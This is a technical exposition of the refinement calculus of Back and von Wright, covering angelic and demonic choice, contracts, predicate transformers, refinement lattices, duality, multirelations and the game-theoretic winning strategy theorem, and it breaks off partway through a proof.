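# Angelic nondeterminism and refinement games as models of goal-directed choice

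## What are contracts, angelic choice and demonic choice?

The refinement calculus is a mathematical theory for reasoning about programs. Ralph-Johan Back invented it in his 1978 doctoral thesis at the University of Helsinki, and he and Joakim von Wright later extended it from programs to any situation in which several agents act under agreed rules. It originally addressed whether a program does what its specification requires, and how a programmer can improve the program while keeping it correct. To handle both questions in one framework, *Refinement Calculus* (Back and von Wright, 1997) treats programs and specifications alike as contracts between agents. An agent is anything that can change the world and choose between courses of action, such as a person, a computer, a process inside a computer, or the programmer building the system. A choice is angelic when the agent whose goal is being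 analysed makes it, and demonic when any other agent does.

### States, actions and contracts

A state is a complete description of the world at one moment. In nearly all the examples, it consists of the values of a few program variables, such as x = 0 and y = 3. An action turns one state into another. The assignment x := x + 1 takes a state with x = 0 to a state with x = 1 and leaves y unchanged, and the action called skip changes nothing.

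A contract is a statement that fixes which actions and choices each agent has, and in what order. A semicolon puts one action after another, and the symbol ⊔ marks a choice. Back and von Wright give this example for a single agent:

x := 1 ; (x := x + y ⊔ skip) ; y := x − 1

The agent first sets x to 1. Then it either adds y to x or does nothing. Finally, it sets y to x − 1. If y starts at 3, adding gives x = 4 and y = 3, while doing nothing gives x = 1 and y = 0.

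A goal gives the agent a reason to prefer one final state to another. The goal, or postcondition, usually written q, is the set of final states that count as success. It may be as narrow as "x = 4 and y = 3" or as wide as "x is positive". In the example, the agent can reach the narrow goal only by adding, but it can reach the wide one either way.

### Who makes the choice

Back and von Wright's simplest illustration is the contract

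x := x + 1 ⊔ x := x + 2

Suppose x is 0. An agent that wants x = 1 takes the first option, and an agent that wants x = 2 takes the second. An agent can achieve either goal, but not both at once.

If another party makes the same choice, we write ⊓ instead of ⊔. The final value of x is still either 1 or 2, but the first agent can no longer be sure of x = 1, or of x = 2. Back and von Wright call the agent whose goal we are analyzing the angel and the other party the demon. The angel can be sure of reaching its goal if at least one option of an angelic choice (⊔) leads there, or if every option of a demonic choice (⊓) does.

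A little arithmetic gives the starting values of x from which the angel can be certain of its goal:

| Goal | Angel chooses (⊔) | Demon chooses (⊓) |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | −1 or 0 | none |
| x = 2 | 0 or 1 | none |
| x = 1 or x = 2 | −1, 0 or 1 | 0 |

The bottom row shows that the angel can be certain of reaching its goal even when it has no control over the choice, provided that the goal includes every outcome the demon may choose. From x = 0, both options satisfy the goal "x = 1 or x = 2", so it makes no difference who chooses.

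### Assertions, assumptions and blame

Real agreements also contain conditions, and somebody has to answer for each of them. An assertion, written {g}, is a condition g that the agent must meet at that point. If g holds, the assertion has no effect and the agent carries on. If g is false, the agent has breached the contract, and it has failed no matter what its goal was. Back and von Wright add an assertion to one branch of a contract much like the earlier one:

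x := 1 ; (x := x + y ; {x > 1} ⊔ x := x + z) ; y := x − 1

If y is zero or negative, the first option leaves x at 1 or below and the agent is in breach. The agent can avoid this by choosing the second option, which has no assertion.

An assumption, written [g], is a condition that the agent relies on. If g is false, the agent has no further obligations and the theory counts it as having succeeded. This is because the agent took on the job on the understanding that g would hold, so it is not to blame when g is false.

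Oddly, this rule lets an agent succeed even at a goal that no state satisfies. If the contract above has [x > 1] in place of {x > 1}, and y is again zero or negative, an agent that takes the first option runs into a false assumption of its own. This frees it from the contract, so it "succeeds" at any goal. Back and von Wright accept this and list choosing such an option among the ways the angel can win. Success in the calculus can therefore mean either that the world has ended up as the agent wished or that nobody may hold the agent to the contract any longer.

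The same condition is often an assertion for one party and an assumption for the other. In Back and von Wright's example, the user of a text editor may open only files that the file system has on record. This is an assertion for the user, who must make sure it holds before asking for a file. The editor's programmer may treat it as an assumption, and if a user violates it, the result can be anything from an error message to a crash.

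With these pieces in place, "satisfying a contract" has an exact meaning. With one agent, the agent can satisfy contract S to establish goal q from a given starting state if it can choose so that one of two things happens:

- it arrives at a final state in q without breaching any assertion of its own, or
- a false assumption frees it from the contract.

If there is a second party, the angel must be able to bring this about whatever that party chooses. The analysis assumes that the second party keeps to the contract. If it does not, the angel is again not at fault and counts as having satisfied the contract. Back and von Wright write the whole relation as σ {| S |} q, where σ is the starting state.

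A breach by the demon thus has the same effect as a false assumption by the angel. *Reasoning About Interactive Systems* (Back, Mikhajlova and von Wright, 1999) uses this to simplify the notation. Conditions no longer need owner labels, because {g} is always the angel's responsibility and [g] is always the demon's.

There is one more way to breach a contract, which is never to finish. A contract may refer back to itself, as in

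X = (x := x + 1 ; X ⊔ skip)

Here the agent either raises x by one and starts again, or stops, so it can bring x to any value at or above the starting one. It could also go on forever, but Back and von Wright count that as a breach, because delaying a task indefinitely is not an acceptable way to carry it out. Back and colleagues explicitly make an agent responsible for ending each repetition, and that agent is in breach if the repetition never ends.

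### Why an indifferent party counts as hostile

Agents that make demonic choices are usually not malicious, despite the name. Back and von Wright say that these other agents need not be hostile; they have their own priorities and are free to follow them. But the angel cannot influence them, so to be certain of reaching its goal, it needs a way of acting that works even if they make the choices that suit it least. An enemy would make those same choices on purpose. Whether the angel can be certain therefore doesn't depend on whether the others are indifferent or hostile, which is also why the analysis takes the form of a game between two opponents.

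The drawback is that the calculus ignores likelihood. Suppose that the other party in the small example picks x := x + 2 ninety-nine times in a hundred. From x = 0, the goal x = 2 is then very likely to be reached, but the calculus still classifies it as unreachable, just as it would if the other party never picked that option.

The same reasoning reduces any number of agents to two sides. Take a contract of Back and von Wright's between a client, a, and a server, b. First x becomes 0. The client then either stops or calls on the server. If it calls, the server sets y to 1 or to 2 as it likes and adds y to x, after which x goes up by one more. The possible final values of x are 0, 2 and 3, and what can be guaranteed depends on whose side the analyst takes:

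- On the client's side, the server is the demon. The client can be sure of x = 0, by stopping, and sure of "2 or 3", by calling. It cannot be sure of 2 alone.
- On the server's side, the client is the demon. The server can rule out 3 by always setting y to 1, or rule out 2 by always setting y to 2, but it cannot prevent 0.
- If the two are allies with a common goal, all their choices are angelic and they can have whichever of the three values they want.

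A third agent would join one camp or the other. It makes no difference to the angel whether two opponents have separate wills or a single one, since it must be ready for every combination of their choices anyway. Back and colleagues state that this merger assumes the allies coordinate their choices to reach the common goal and the opponents coordinate theirs to prevent it. The assumption about the opponents is cautious, and at worst it excludes some goals that the angel might have reached with luck. But if the allies fail to coordinate, they may miss a goal that is reachable according to the analysis.

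### What "free choice" means for a computer

Back and von Wright justify saying that a server "likes" one value of y better than another by explaining free choice in a computer system as mostly a matter of hidden information. The server's internal state may completely determine its behaviour, but the client has no access to that state, so the choice is arbitrary from the client's side and the client has to allow for every outcome. Random physical events and unknown details of timing can have the same effect. Much of the hiding is deliberate, because designers of large systems disclose as little as possible about how each component behaves so that they can change it later without disrupting the others.

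Whether a choice is angelic or demonic therefore depends on the point of view. Someone programming the client is uncertain about the server's internal choices, so the server is the demon. The roles are reversed for someone programming the server, who is uncertain about which requests clients will send.

Another of Back and von Wright's contracts has a person on one side and a computer on the other:

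{x, e := x₀, e₀ | x₀ ≥ 0 ∧ e₀ > 0} ; [x := x₁ | −e ≤ x − x₁² ≤ e]

The purpose is to compute a square root. The part in braces is an angelic update, in which the angel picks any next state that the stated relation allows. Here the user enters a nonnegative number x and a margin of error e greater than zero. The part in square brackets is a demonic update, in which the demon picks the next state in the same way. Here the computer replaces x with a number whose square is within e of the x the user entered. If a relation allows no next state, the party whose turn it is has breached the contract.

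Suppose the user enters 2 with a margin of 0.1. The computer may return 1.4, whose square is 1.96. It may also return −1.4, because the contract does not rule out the negative root. Most square-root programs would never do so, but a user who relies on this contract alone cannot count on a positive answer. The demon can choose any behaviour the contract permits, including those its writer forgot to exclude.

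### Where the calculus came from

The two kinds of choice entered computer science separately. In 1967 Robert Floyd proposed that programmers should be able to write algorithms with a command CHOICE, which picks a number, and commands SUCCESS and FAILURE, which mark good endings and dead ends. *FORTRAN-based non-deterministic language*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia of programming languages HOPL, includes a 1974 introduction by Cohen and Carton that explains the idea with the problem of placing eight queens on a chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. The program takes one column at a time and chooses a row. A mechanical translation turns this into an ordinary program that saves old values. When a queen does not fit, the program restores those values, returns to an earlier choice and tries another number. The choice is angelic because one good sequence of rows is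 enough, and the translated program searches for one by trial and error.

Edsger Dijkstra's *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (1975) used demonic choice. It let a program list several commands, each with a condition, or guard, and let the machine execute any command whose guard is true. One of his programs finds the position of a largest value in a list. If two positions tie, it may end at either, so the programmer has to make sure that both are acceptable. To reason about such programs, Dijkstra defined the weakest precondition, a condition that holds in exactly those starting states from which the program is guaranteed to finish with the goal achieved, whichever commands the machine picks. He admitted that he had at first resisted the idea of nondeterministic programs. On the hardware he was used to, a program that behaved differently from one run to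 the next usually meant a broken machine.

Back built on this work in his thesis, *On the correctness of refinement steps in program development* (1978), and in its revised version, *Correctness Preserving Program Refinements* (1980). His central notion was refinement, a relation between two versions of a program in which the second preserves the correctness of the first. Few others took it up until about 1987, when Carroll Morgan and Joseph Morris began to publish on it and added the statements that now serve as assumptions. Those statements broke Dijkstra's "Law of the Excluded Miracle", under which no program can achieve an impossible goal.

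Until then most of this work had treated every choice as demonic. In 1989 Back and von Wright's *Duality in Specification Languages* credited Jacobs and Gries, and more generally Broy, with earlier studies of angelic choice, and put both kinds of choice in a single lattice of statements. In this ordering, the angelic choice between two statements is their least upper bound, and the demonic choice is their greatest lower bound. Back and von Wright's 1998 textbook recast the theory in terms of contracts and games. Back's *Refinement Calculus as a Theory of Contracts* (2010) made contracts, which can be analysed from the point of view of any agent or coalition, the foundation of the whole calculus, and used them to bring together subjects as different as concurrency, interactive programs and games.

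## How does the calculus compute what an agent can achieve?

Back and von Wright work out whether an agent can satisfy a contract by calculating backwards from the goal, rather than tracing every choice that every party might make. They treat a contract S as a function that takes a goal q and returns S.q, the set of all starting states from which the angel can satisfy S to establish q. (Most textbooks write S.q as S(q).) Logicians call a set of states a predicate, so S, which maps predicates to predicates, is a predicate transformer. Their method extends Dijkstra's weakest precondition to contracts in which some choices are angelic.

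### The rule for each construct

Every construct has its own rule, and together the rules determine S.q for any contract built from these constructs. In the table, ∩ means "in both sets", ∪ means "in at least one set", and ¬g is the set of states in which g is false.

| Contract | Starting states from which the angel can reach q |
|---|---|
| x := e | those that satisfy q after e replaces x in it |
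| {g} | g ∩ q |
| [g] | ¬g ∪ q |
| {R} | those from which R allows at least one move into q |
| [R] | those from which every move that R allows ends in q |
| S ; T | S.(T.q) |
| S ⊔ T | S.q ∪ T.q |
| S ⊓ T | S.q ∩ T.q |

An assertion {g} changes nothing, so the angel needs both g and the goal to hold already. With an assumption [g], it is enough that g is false. If R allows no move from some state, the update {R} reaches no goal from there, while the update [R] reaches every goal, because "every move ends in q" is trivially true when there are no moves. The rule for sequences makes the calculation run backwards, because when S is followed by T, the goal for S becomes T.q, the set of states from which T can reach the goal.

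Take the earlier contract x := 1 ; (x := x + y ⊔ skip) ; y := x − 1, with the goal "x = 4 and y = 3":

1. Just before the last assignment, the state must satisfy x = 4 and x − 1 = 3, which amounts to x = 4.
2. Just before the choice, it must satisfy x + y = 4 (for the option of adding) or x = 4 (for the option of doing nothing).
3. Before the first assignment, 1 replaces x, which gives 1 + y = 4 or 1 = 4. The second is impossible, so the answer is y = 3.

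The angel can therefore reach this goal exactly when y starts at 3. If the demon makes the choice, the "or" in step 2 becomes "and", and no starting state satisfies the condition.

For the earlier square-root contract, the same method shows that no inputs can guarantee a nonnegative answer. For any x ≥ 0 and e > 0 the user enters, some negative number has a square within e of x, so the set of starting states for that goal is empty.

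An ordinary conditional needs no new rule. Back and von Wright define "if g then S else T" as

({g} ; S) ⊔ ({¬g} ; T)

and show that ([g] ; S) ⊓ ([¬g] ; T) is the same contract. In the first version the angel chooses, but it would breach the contract by taking the branch whose condition is false. In the second the demon chooses, and it would release the angel by taking that branch. Each party has only one sensible option, so it makes no difference who chooses.

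### Refinement and the lattice of contracts

Refinement compares two contracts by what the angel can achieve with them. Contract T refines contract S, written S ⊑ T, if S.q ⊆ T.q for every goal q. T is then at least as good for the angel as S, whatever its goal and starting state. Two contracts that refine each other are equal in the theory, even if they are written differently. Some contracts are not comparable. For example, neither x := 1 nor x := 2 refines the other, because each achieves a goal that the other does not.

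The angelic choice S ⊔ T refines both S and T, because the union S.q ∪ T.q contains both S.q and T.q. It is the least contract that does so, since for any contract U that refines both, U.q must contain that union for every q. By the same argument with intersections, the demonic choice S ⊓ T is the greatest contract that both S and T refine. The argument works for any collection of contracts, even an infinite or empty one, so contracts form a complete lattice under this order.

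The bottom of the lattice is abort, which returns the empty set for every goal, and the top is magic, which returns the set of all states for every goal. The impossible assertion {false} is abort, and the impossible assumption [false] is magic. An angelic choice with no options is also abort, because the angel loses when it has nothing to choose from. A demonic choice with no options is magic, because the demon loses. Back and von Wright read abort as any loss of control over a program, such as a crash or an infinite loop. No program can implement magic, and they compare it to imaginary numbers, which simplify calculations without having a counterpart in reality.

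Many contracts behave like abort from some starting states and like magic from others. A contract S behaves like magic from the states in S.∅, where ∅ is the goal that no state satisfies, because the angel can free itself from the contract there. It behaves like abort from the states outside S.true, where true is the goal that every state satisfies, because the angel cannot avoid a breach there. From the remaining states, the angel can reach some goals but not others.

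The earlier contract with an assumption in one branch illustrates the first calculation:

x := 1 ; (x := x + y ; [x > 1] ⊔ x := x + z) ; y := x − 1

With ∅ as the goal, the second option contributes no states. The first contributes the states in which x + y ≤ 1, because the assumption is false there. Substituting 1 for x gives y ≤ 0, which matches the earlier result.

### Two ways to improve a contract

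Back and von Wright name two ways to increase what the angel can achieve. One is to add an angelic option, which gives S ⊑ S ⊔ T because a union can only enlarge the set of starting states. The other is to remove a demonic option, which gives S ⊓ T ⊑ S because the intersection of two sets is contained in each of them.

Removing demonic options is how a specification becomes a program. The contract x := 0 ⊓ x := 1 ⊓ … ⊓ x := 9 specifies only that x ends up as a digit, and whoever implements it may settle on any of the ten. Two successive refinements are

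x := 0 ⊓ x := 1 ⊓ … ⊓ x := 9 ⊑ x := 3 ⊓ x := 7 ⊑ x := 3

The user of the specification had to accept any digit, so a program that always delivers 3 satisfies it. Angelic choice is refined in the opposite way, by adding options. The update {x := n | n > x} lets the angel raise x to any larger value. Its refinement {x := n | n ≥ x} also lets the angel leave x unchanged.

Both kinds of change can go too far. Removing the demon's only option leaves an empty demonic choice, so the refined contract contains a miracle. Under this order, a stronger assumption also counts as an improvement. Replacing [x ≥ 0] with [x ≥ 10] is a refinement because it frees the angel from its obligations in more states, though a customer might well consider the new contract worse. The order measures only what the angel can achieve or be released from, not how often the contract leads to a useful result.

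Transferring a choice from the demon to the angel is normally also an improvement, since S ⊓ T ⊑ S ⊔ T. For updates, however, [R] ⊑ {R} holds only if R allows at least one move from every state. In a state where R allows no move, the angel wins if the demon has to choose and loses if the angel has to choose.

### Why a part can be refined inside a whole

Contracts are monotonic, which means that if the goal grows, the set of starting states from which the angel can achieve it grows or stays the same. In symbols, q ⊆ q′ implies S.q ⊆ S.q′. For example, an angel that can guarantee x = 1 can guarantee "x = 1 or x = 2" from the same state by acting in the same way. Monotonicity makes it possible to improve one part of a large contract without checking the whole again.

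Every rule in the table is monotonic in q. Enlarging q enlarges g ∩ q and ¬g ∪ q, and an update that could reach the smaller goal can reach the larger one. Unions and intersections grow when their parts grow. For a sequence, a larger q makes T.q larger, and so makes S.(T.q) larger. Back and von Wright conclude that every contract built from these constructs is monotonic.

Suppose T′ refines T, where T is the second half of the contract S ; T. For any goal q, T.q ⊆ T′.q. Because S is monotonic, S.(T.q) ⊆ S.(T′.q), so S ; T′ refines S ; T. If S′ refines S instead, then S.(T.q) ⊆ S′.(T.q) follows directly, so S′ ; T refines S ; T. Refining a part of either kind of choice also refines the whole choice. A programmer can therefore refine any part of a contract and know that the whole has improved or stayed the same.

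The argument fails for functions that are not monotonic. One such function, N, turns each goal into its complement, so N.q = ¬q. The contract skip refines abort, but replacing abort with skip after N makes the whole worse, because N ; abort returns the set of all states for every goal, while N ; skip returns only ¬q. No contract behaves like N, because an agent that can reach a goal does not lose that ability when the goal becomes easier.

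Monotonicity also gives a meaning to contracts that refer back to themselves. Hesselink (1994), in *Nondeterminacy and recursion via stacks and games*, uses this example, in which x is an integer:

X = skip ⊔ (x := 2x ; (skip ⊓ x := x + 1) ; X)

The angel either stops or doubles x. If it doubles, the demon may add 1, and the angel then faces the same decision again. Let the goal be that x is 5, 8 or 9. A starting value belongs to the answer W if it is already one of these three, or if both 2x and 2x + 1 belong to W. This describes W in terms of itself, so the calculation starts with the empty set and adds values in rounds:

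- The first round gives 5, 8 and 9.
- The second adds 4, because 8 and 9 are both in the set.
- The third adds 2, because 4 and 5 are both in the set.
- The fourth adds nothing, so W is {2, 4, 5, 8, 9}.

The angel doubles x from 2 to 4. If the demon then raises it to 5, the angel stops. If the demon leaves it at 4, the angel doubles it again and stops at 8 or 9.

The set of all integers also fits the description of W, since 2x and 2x + 1 are always integers. But it includes starting values such as 1, from which the angel cannot force its goal and can only keep doubling. Hesselink therefore takes the least solution, which excludes these values and agrees with the rule that an angel who never finishes is in breach. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that a least solution exists whenever the function is monotonic on a complete lattice, as it is here.

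### Duality

Duality expresses a change of side, in which the angel and the demon swap roles, as an operation on contracts. Back and von Wright define the dual S° of a contract S by

S°.q = ¬S.(¬q)

S°.q contains the starting states from which the angel of S cannot force the final state outside q. For an assertion, the definition gives {g}°.q = ¬(g ∩ ¬q) = ¬g ∪ q, which is the rule for the assumption [g]. Similar calculations show that ° swaps ⊔ with ⊓, {R} with [R], and abort with magic. It leaves assignments and the order of a sequence unchanged.

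The contract x := x + 1 ⊔ x := x + 2 can reach x = 1 only from −1 and 0. Its dual, x := x + 1 ⊓ x := x + 2, can reach the opposite goal, x ≠ 1, from every other value. Every starting state is in exactly one of these two sets, so either one party can bring about x = 1 or the other can prevent it.

Duality reverses refinement, so if T refines S, then S° refines T°. A change that helps the angel never helps its opponent. Every law about angelic choice also has a dual law about demonic choice, which needs no separate proof.

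### Why angelic choice breaks Dijkstra's law

Dijkstra's programs contained only demonic choice, and they obeyed a law called conjunctivity:

S.(p ∩ q) = S.p ∩ S.q

Under demonic choice, a program that is sure to achieve p and sure to achieve q is sure to achieve both together, because every possible outcome lies in both p and q.

Angelic choice breaks the conjunctivity law, because the option that achieves one goal may not achieve another. Hesselink's example is the command j := 0 ⊔ j := 1. From any state, it can establish j = 0 and it can establish j = 1, but it can never establish both at once. Hesselink remarks that the command seems to guess which goal we have in mind, and that one might therefore prefer to call it a specification. In the language of contracts, the agent doesn't need to guess, because the goal is fixed before it chooses.

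Contracts with only angelic choice obey the dual law, S.(p ∪ q) = S.p ∪ S.q, but demonic choice breaks it. In the earlier demonic choice between x := x + 1 and x := x + 2, for example, the angel can guarantee "x = 1 or x = 2" from x = 0, but neither value alone. When a contract contains both kinds of choice, monotonicity guarantees only one inclusion from each law: S.(p ∩ q) lies inside S.p ∩ S.q, and S.p ∪ S.q lies inside S.(p ∪ q).

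### From relations to multirelations

Because contracts need not be conjunctive, a relation cannot represent all of them. Programs are often described as relations, which are lists of pairs matching each starting state with every final state it may lead to. The contracts x := 1 ⊔ x := 2 and x := 1 ⊓ x := 2 have the same pairs, because x may end as 1 or 2 in both, and the pairs do not show who chooses. A reader can treat all the choices in a relation as demonic, or all of them as angelic, but cannot mix the two.

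*Angelic Nondeterminism in the Unifying Theories of Programming* (Cavalcanti, Woodcock and Dunne, 2006) works this out for Tony Hoare and He Jifeng's framework, which describes many styles of programming as relations. The paper turns each relation into a predicate transformer that takes a goal and returns the starting states from which no pair in the relation leads outside that goal. The resulting transformers are exactly those that obey the conjunctivity law for every collection of goals, however large. Angelic choice breaks this law, so these relations cannot express it alongside demonic choice.

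Taking the least upper bound among relations does not help either. The least upper bound of x := 1 and x := 2 contains only the pairs the two relations share. They share none, so the bound is the empty relation, which is magic under the demonic reading. The angel could then achieve anything, when it should only be able to choose between the two values.

The remedy is to relate each starting state to sets of final states. Cavalcanti and colleagues take this model, called binary multirelations, from work that Rewitzky published in 2003. Each set represents a goal, and a starting state is related to it if the angel can guarantee that the final state lies in the set. The model distinguishes the two contracts because x := 1 ⊔ x := 2 relates a starting state to every goal that allows x = 1 or x = 2, while x := 1 ⊓ x := 2 relates it only to goals that allow both.

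Because contracts are monotonic, each of these collections is up-closed, meaning that if it contains a set, it also contains every superset of that set. Back and von Wright, who call their version of the model the choice semantics, prove that, conversely, any assignment of an up-closed collection to each starting state corresponds to exactly one monotonic predicate transformer. The two models therefore carry the same information. A predicate transformer takes a goal and returns starting states, while a multirelation takes a starting state and returns goals. Keimel (2018), in *On the equivalence of state transformer semantics and predicate transformer semantics*, traces many such equivalences, including some for programs with probabilities, to the same step of swapping the order of two arguments.

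Running one contract after another is less direct in this forward model. To reach q with S ; T, the angel needs a set p that it can guarantee with S, and it must be able to guarantee q with T from every state in p, because the demon may pick any of them. *Angelic Processes* (Ribeiro, 2014) extends the multirelational approach to programs that keep interacting with their surroundings. In its model, angelic choice avoids divergence, in which a process runs out of control.

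### One move each

The multirelational picture suggests a very short game. The angel names a set of final states that it can guarantee, and the demon picks one state from the set. The normal form theorem, which Back and von Wright credit in this version to von Wright, confirms that this game is enough. Every monotonic predicate transformer S equals a single angelic update followed by a single demonic update:

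S = {P} ; [Q]

Here P allows a move from a state σ to any set δ such that σ is in S.δ, and Q allows a move from δ to any state in δ. The intermediate "state" is therefore a set of states.

By the rules for updates, {P} ; [Q] reaches q from σ exactly when there is some set δ such that σ is in S.δ and δ ⊆ q. If such a set exists, σ is also in S.q, because S is monotonic. Conversely, if σ is in S.q, the angel can choose q as δ. S and {P} ; [Q] therefore reach the same goals from the same states.

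A contract's normal form has two turns, however many the contract itself has. In the earlier example of a client and a server, the client could either stop with x = 0 or call the server, which would make x either 2 or 3. In normal form, looking only at x, the client names {0}, {2, 3} or a larger set containing one of them, and the server then picks a value from that set.

By duality there is a second normal form in which the demon moves first. So the order of the moves is not something that a predicate transformer records. A pair of contracts from one of Back and von Wright's exercises makes this concrete:

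- A = (x := 1 ⊔ x := 2) ⊓ (x := 1 ⊔ x := 3)
- B = x := 1 ⊔ (x := 2 ⊓ x := 3)

In A the demon moves first and decides whether the angel chooses between 1 and 2 or between 1 and 3. In B the angel moves first and either sets x to 1 or lets the demon choose between 2 and 3. The trees of possible moves for A and B have different shapes.

The rules nevertheless give A and B the same result for every goal. With A, the angel can reach q if q allows at least one of 1 and 2, and at least one of 1 and 3. With B, it can reach q if q allows 1, or allows both 2 and 3. These conditions are equivalent by the distributive law of logic, so A = B. For the goal "x = 2 or x = 3", the angel wins A by waiting for the demon's move and then taking 2 or 3, whichever is available. It wins B by immediately letting the demon choose between 2 and 3.

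The angel must respond to the demon's move to win contract A for that goal, but it can win contract B without observing anything. The predicate transformer gives which goals an agent can reach from which states, but only the game shows the moves that reach them.

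## When does a correctness proof mean that the agent can win?

The rules for S.q give a set of starting states without describing how the game is played. Back and von Wright therefore define the game separately, by listing its legal moves, and then prove that S.q is exactly the set of states from which the angel has a winning strategy. Their definition covers contracts built from updates, sequences and choices, but not repetition. Assignments, assertions and assumptions need no separate rules because each is a special kind of update.

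### The rules of play

A configuration is a pair (S, σ), where S is the part of the contract that the players still have to carry out and σ is the current state. The next step in S determines whose turn it is:

| Next step | Who moves | Legal moves | If there are none |
|---|---|---|---|
| {R} | angel | to any state that R allows | the angel loses |
| [R] | demon | to any state that R allows | the angel wins |
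| ⊔ | angel | to any of the options, in the same state | the angel loses |
| ⊓ | demon | to any of the options, in the same state | the angel wins |

In a sequence S ; T, the players finish S and then play T from the state they reached. A player who has no legal move on their turn must quit, and the rest of the contract no longer matters.

A play is a sequence of configurations, each reached from the one before by a legal move, that ends when nothing remains to be done. The angel wins if the final state is in the goal q or the demon has had to quit.

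A strategy is a function that assigns a move to every configuration in which it is the angel's turn. It is a winning strategy if the angel always wins by following it, whatever the demon does. The move may depend on everything in the state, including variables that a real agent might not be able to see.

Such a strategy ignores how the play reached its current configuration, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* lets a strategy depend on all earlier moves. Mamouras (2016), in *Synthesis of Strategies Using the Hoare Logic of Angelic and Demonic Nondeterminism*, calls strategies that ignore earlier moves memoryless or positional. Ignoring them does not weaken the angel here, because the remaining contract and the current state determine everything that can still happen.

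### A small game in full

Back and von Wright illustrate the definitions with a game whose state is a single integer x. The relation inc allows x to rise from 0 to 1 or 2, and from 1 to 2. The relation dec allows x to fall from 0 to −1 or −2, and from −1 to −2. Neither relation allows any other move. The contract is

S = ([inc] ; ({dec} ⊔ [inc])) ⊓ (({dec} ⊔ [inc]) ; {dec})

The demon first chooses the left or right half. In the left half, the demon raises x, and the angel then chooses whether to lower x or make the demon raise it again. In the right half, the angel makes that choice first and then must lower x.

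Let x start at 0, and let the goal q be "x = 2 or x = −2". The angel wins this play:

1. The demon picks the left half.
2. The demon raises x to 1.
3. The angel picks [inc].
4. The demon has to raise x to 2, and the play ends in the goal.

It loses this one:

1. The demon picks the right half.
2. The angel picks [inc].
3. The demon raises x to 1.
4. The angel has to lower x, but dec allows no move from 1, so it quits.

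The angel's mistake was choosing [inc] in the right half. It should have picked {dec}, then lowered x to −1 and then to −2. The angel would also have lost by going straight to −2, because it would then have had to lower x again and had no legal move.

A complete winning strategy from x = 0 is to pick [inc] in the left half, and in the right half to pick {dec} and go down one step at a time. If the demon raises x to 2 at once in the left half, the angel's choice of [inc] leaves the demon with no move, and the angel wins by default.

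The rules for S.q should agree with this strategy. Working backwards:

1. The update {dec} reaches q from −1 and 0. The update [inc] reaches q from every integer except 0, because from 1 the only move leads to 2, and from all the others the demon has no move.
2. Together these sets cover every integer, so the left half reaches q from everywhere.
3. In the right half, the first step has to reach {−1, 0}, from which the last step can reach q. The update {dec} can do this only from 0. The update [inc] does it from every integer except 0 and 1, again because the demon has no move.
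4. The right half therefore reaches q from every integer except 1, and so does S as a whole.

The starting state x = 0 is in S.q, as the strategy requires. Back and von Wright calculate that x = 0 is the only winning start, but they make a slip. In step 1 they count states without a demonic move as wins, but in step 3 they treat the set for [inc] as empty. From x = 2, for instance, the angel wins whichever half the demon picks. Their answer is still correct in a narrower sense, since x = 0 is the only start from which any play ends at 2 or −2. From the other winning states, the angel wins only because the demon has to quit.

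The angel cannot force the goal "x = 1 or x = −1" from x = 0. The demon picks the left half and raises x to 1. If the angel then picks {dec}, it has no move, and if it picks [inc], the demon raises x to 2. The angel also fails in the right half, because it has to lower x twice or quit.

Refining the contract can make this goal attainable. Giving the angel the option of doing nothing at two points is enough:

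T = ([inc] ; ({dec} ⊔ [inc] ⊔ skip)) ⊓ (({dec} ⊔ [inc]) ; ({dec} ⊔ skip))

In the left half, the angel now stops if the demon raises x to 1, and picks [inc] if the demon raises it to 2. In the right half, the angel lowers x to −1 and stops. Back and von Wright's refinement adds two options for the angel and removes two of the demon's, including one that was the demon's only move at that point. Removing that move creates a new miracle, which accounts for part of the angel's gain in their version.

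### Why every play ends

Each move uses up part of the contract, so if the contract has no repetition, every play ends. The proof takes some care because a choice may have infinitely many options, and then there may be no limit on how long a play can be. For example, suppose that the angel first picks any natural number n, and the demon then has to make n + 1 moves. Every play ends, but the angel can exceed any limit of m moves by picking n = m.

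Back and von Wright prove this with ordinals, which continue the natural numbers beyond infinity: after 0, 1, 2 and so on come ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and further numbers. They give each contract a size:

- The empty contract has size 0, and an update has size 1.
- A choice has a size one greater than the limit of the sizes of its options.
- A sequence S ; T has the size of T plus the size of S, in that order.

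In the example, the options have sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the limit is ω and the whole contract has size ω + 1. The angel's first move reduces the size to n + 1, and each demonic move then reduces it by one. Every legal move in any contract reduces the size, and a sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever.

The order of addition in a sequence matters because reducing the right-hand term always reduces the sum, but reducing the left-hand term may not. For example, 1 + ω and 2 + ω both equal ω. The players carry out S first, so its size has to be on the right.

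Logicians call a game well-founded if one player has won after finitely many moves in every play, even if there is no single limit on the number of moves for all plays. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Gale and Frank Stewart proved in 1953 that in every well-founded game, one of the players has a winning strategy. This agrees with the earlier result from duality. Hesselink extended the game interpretation to contracts that refer back to themselves, where plays can be infinite.

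### The winning strategy theorem

Back and von Wright proved that, for every contract S, starting state σ and goal q, the angel has a winning strategy if and only if σ is in S.q. A contract S is correct for a precondition p and a goal q if p ⊆ S.q. Proving correctness therefore proves that the angel can win from every state in p. Proving the refinement S ⊑ T shows that, for every goal, the angel can win T from any state where it can win S.

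The proof takes the constructs one by one. For choices and sequences, it assumes that the theorem already holds for the smaller contracts inside them. Three cases are short:

- In a demonic update [R], the angel makes no moves. It wins if every move that R allows ends in q, which is the rule for [R].q.
- In an angelic update {R}, a winning strategy has to pick a move into q. One exists if R allows at least one such move, which is the rule for {R}.q.
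- In an angelic choice, a winning strategy picks some option Sᵢ and then wins it, so σ is in Sᵢ.q. Conversely, the angel can extend a winning strategy for Sᵢ with the instruction to pick Sᵢ first. This never conflicts with the rest of the strategy, because the whole choice cannot come up again while the players carry out one of its options.

Demonic choice is harder. A strategy that wins the whole choice clearly wins each option. For the converse, suppose that the angel has a winning strategy fᵢ for each option Sᵢ. It would like to see which option the demon picks and then follow the matching strategy. But a strategy may depend only on the current configuration, which does not record the demon's earlier choice. Take the contract

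(x := 1 ; U) ⊓ (x := 0 ; x := 1 ; U), where U = y := 0 ⊔ y := 1

Both options lead to the same configuration, with x = 1 and U still to come. If the goal allows either value of y, f₁ may set y to 0 there while f₂ sets it to 1.

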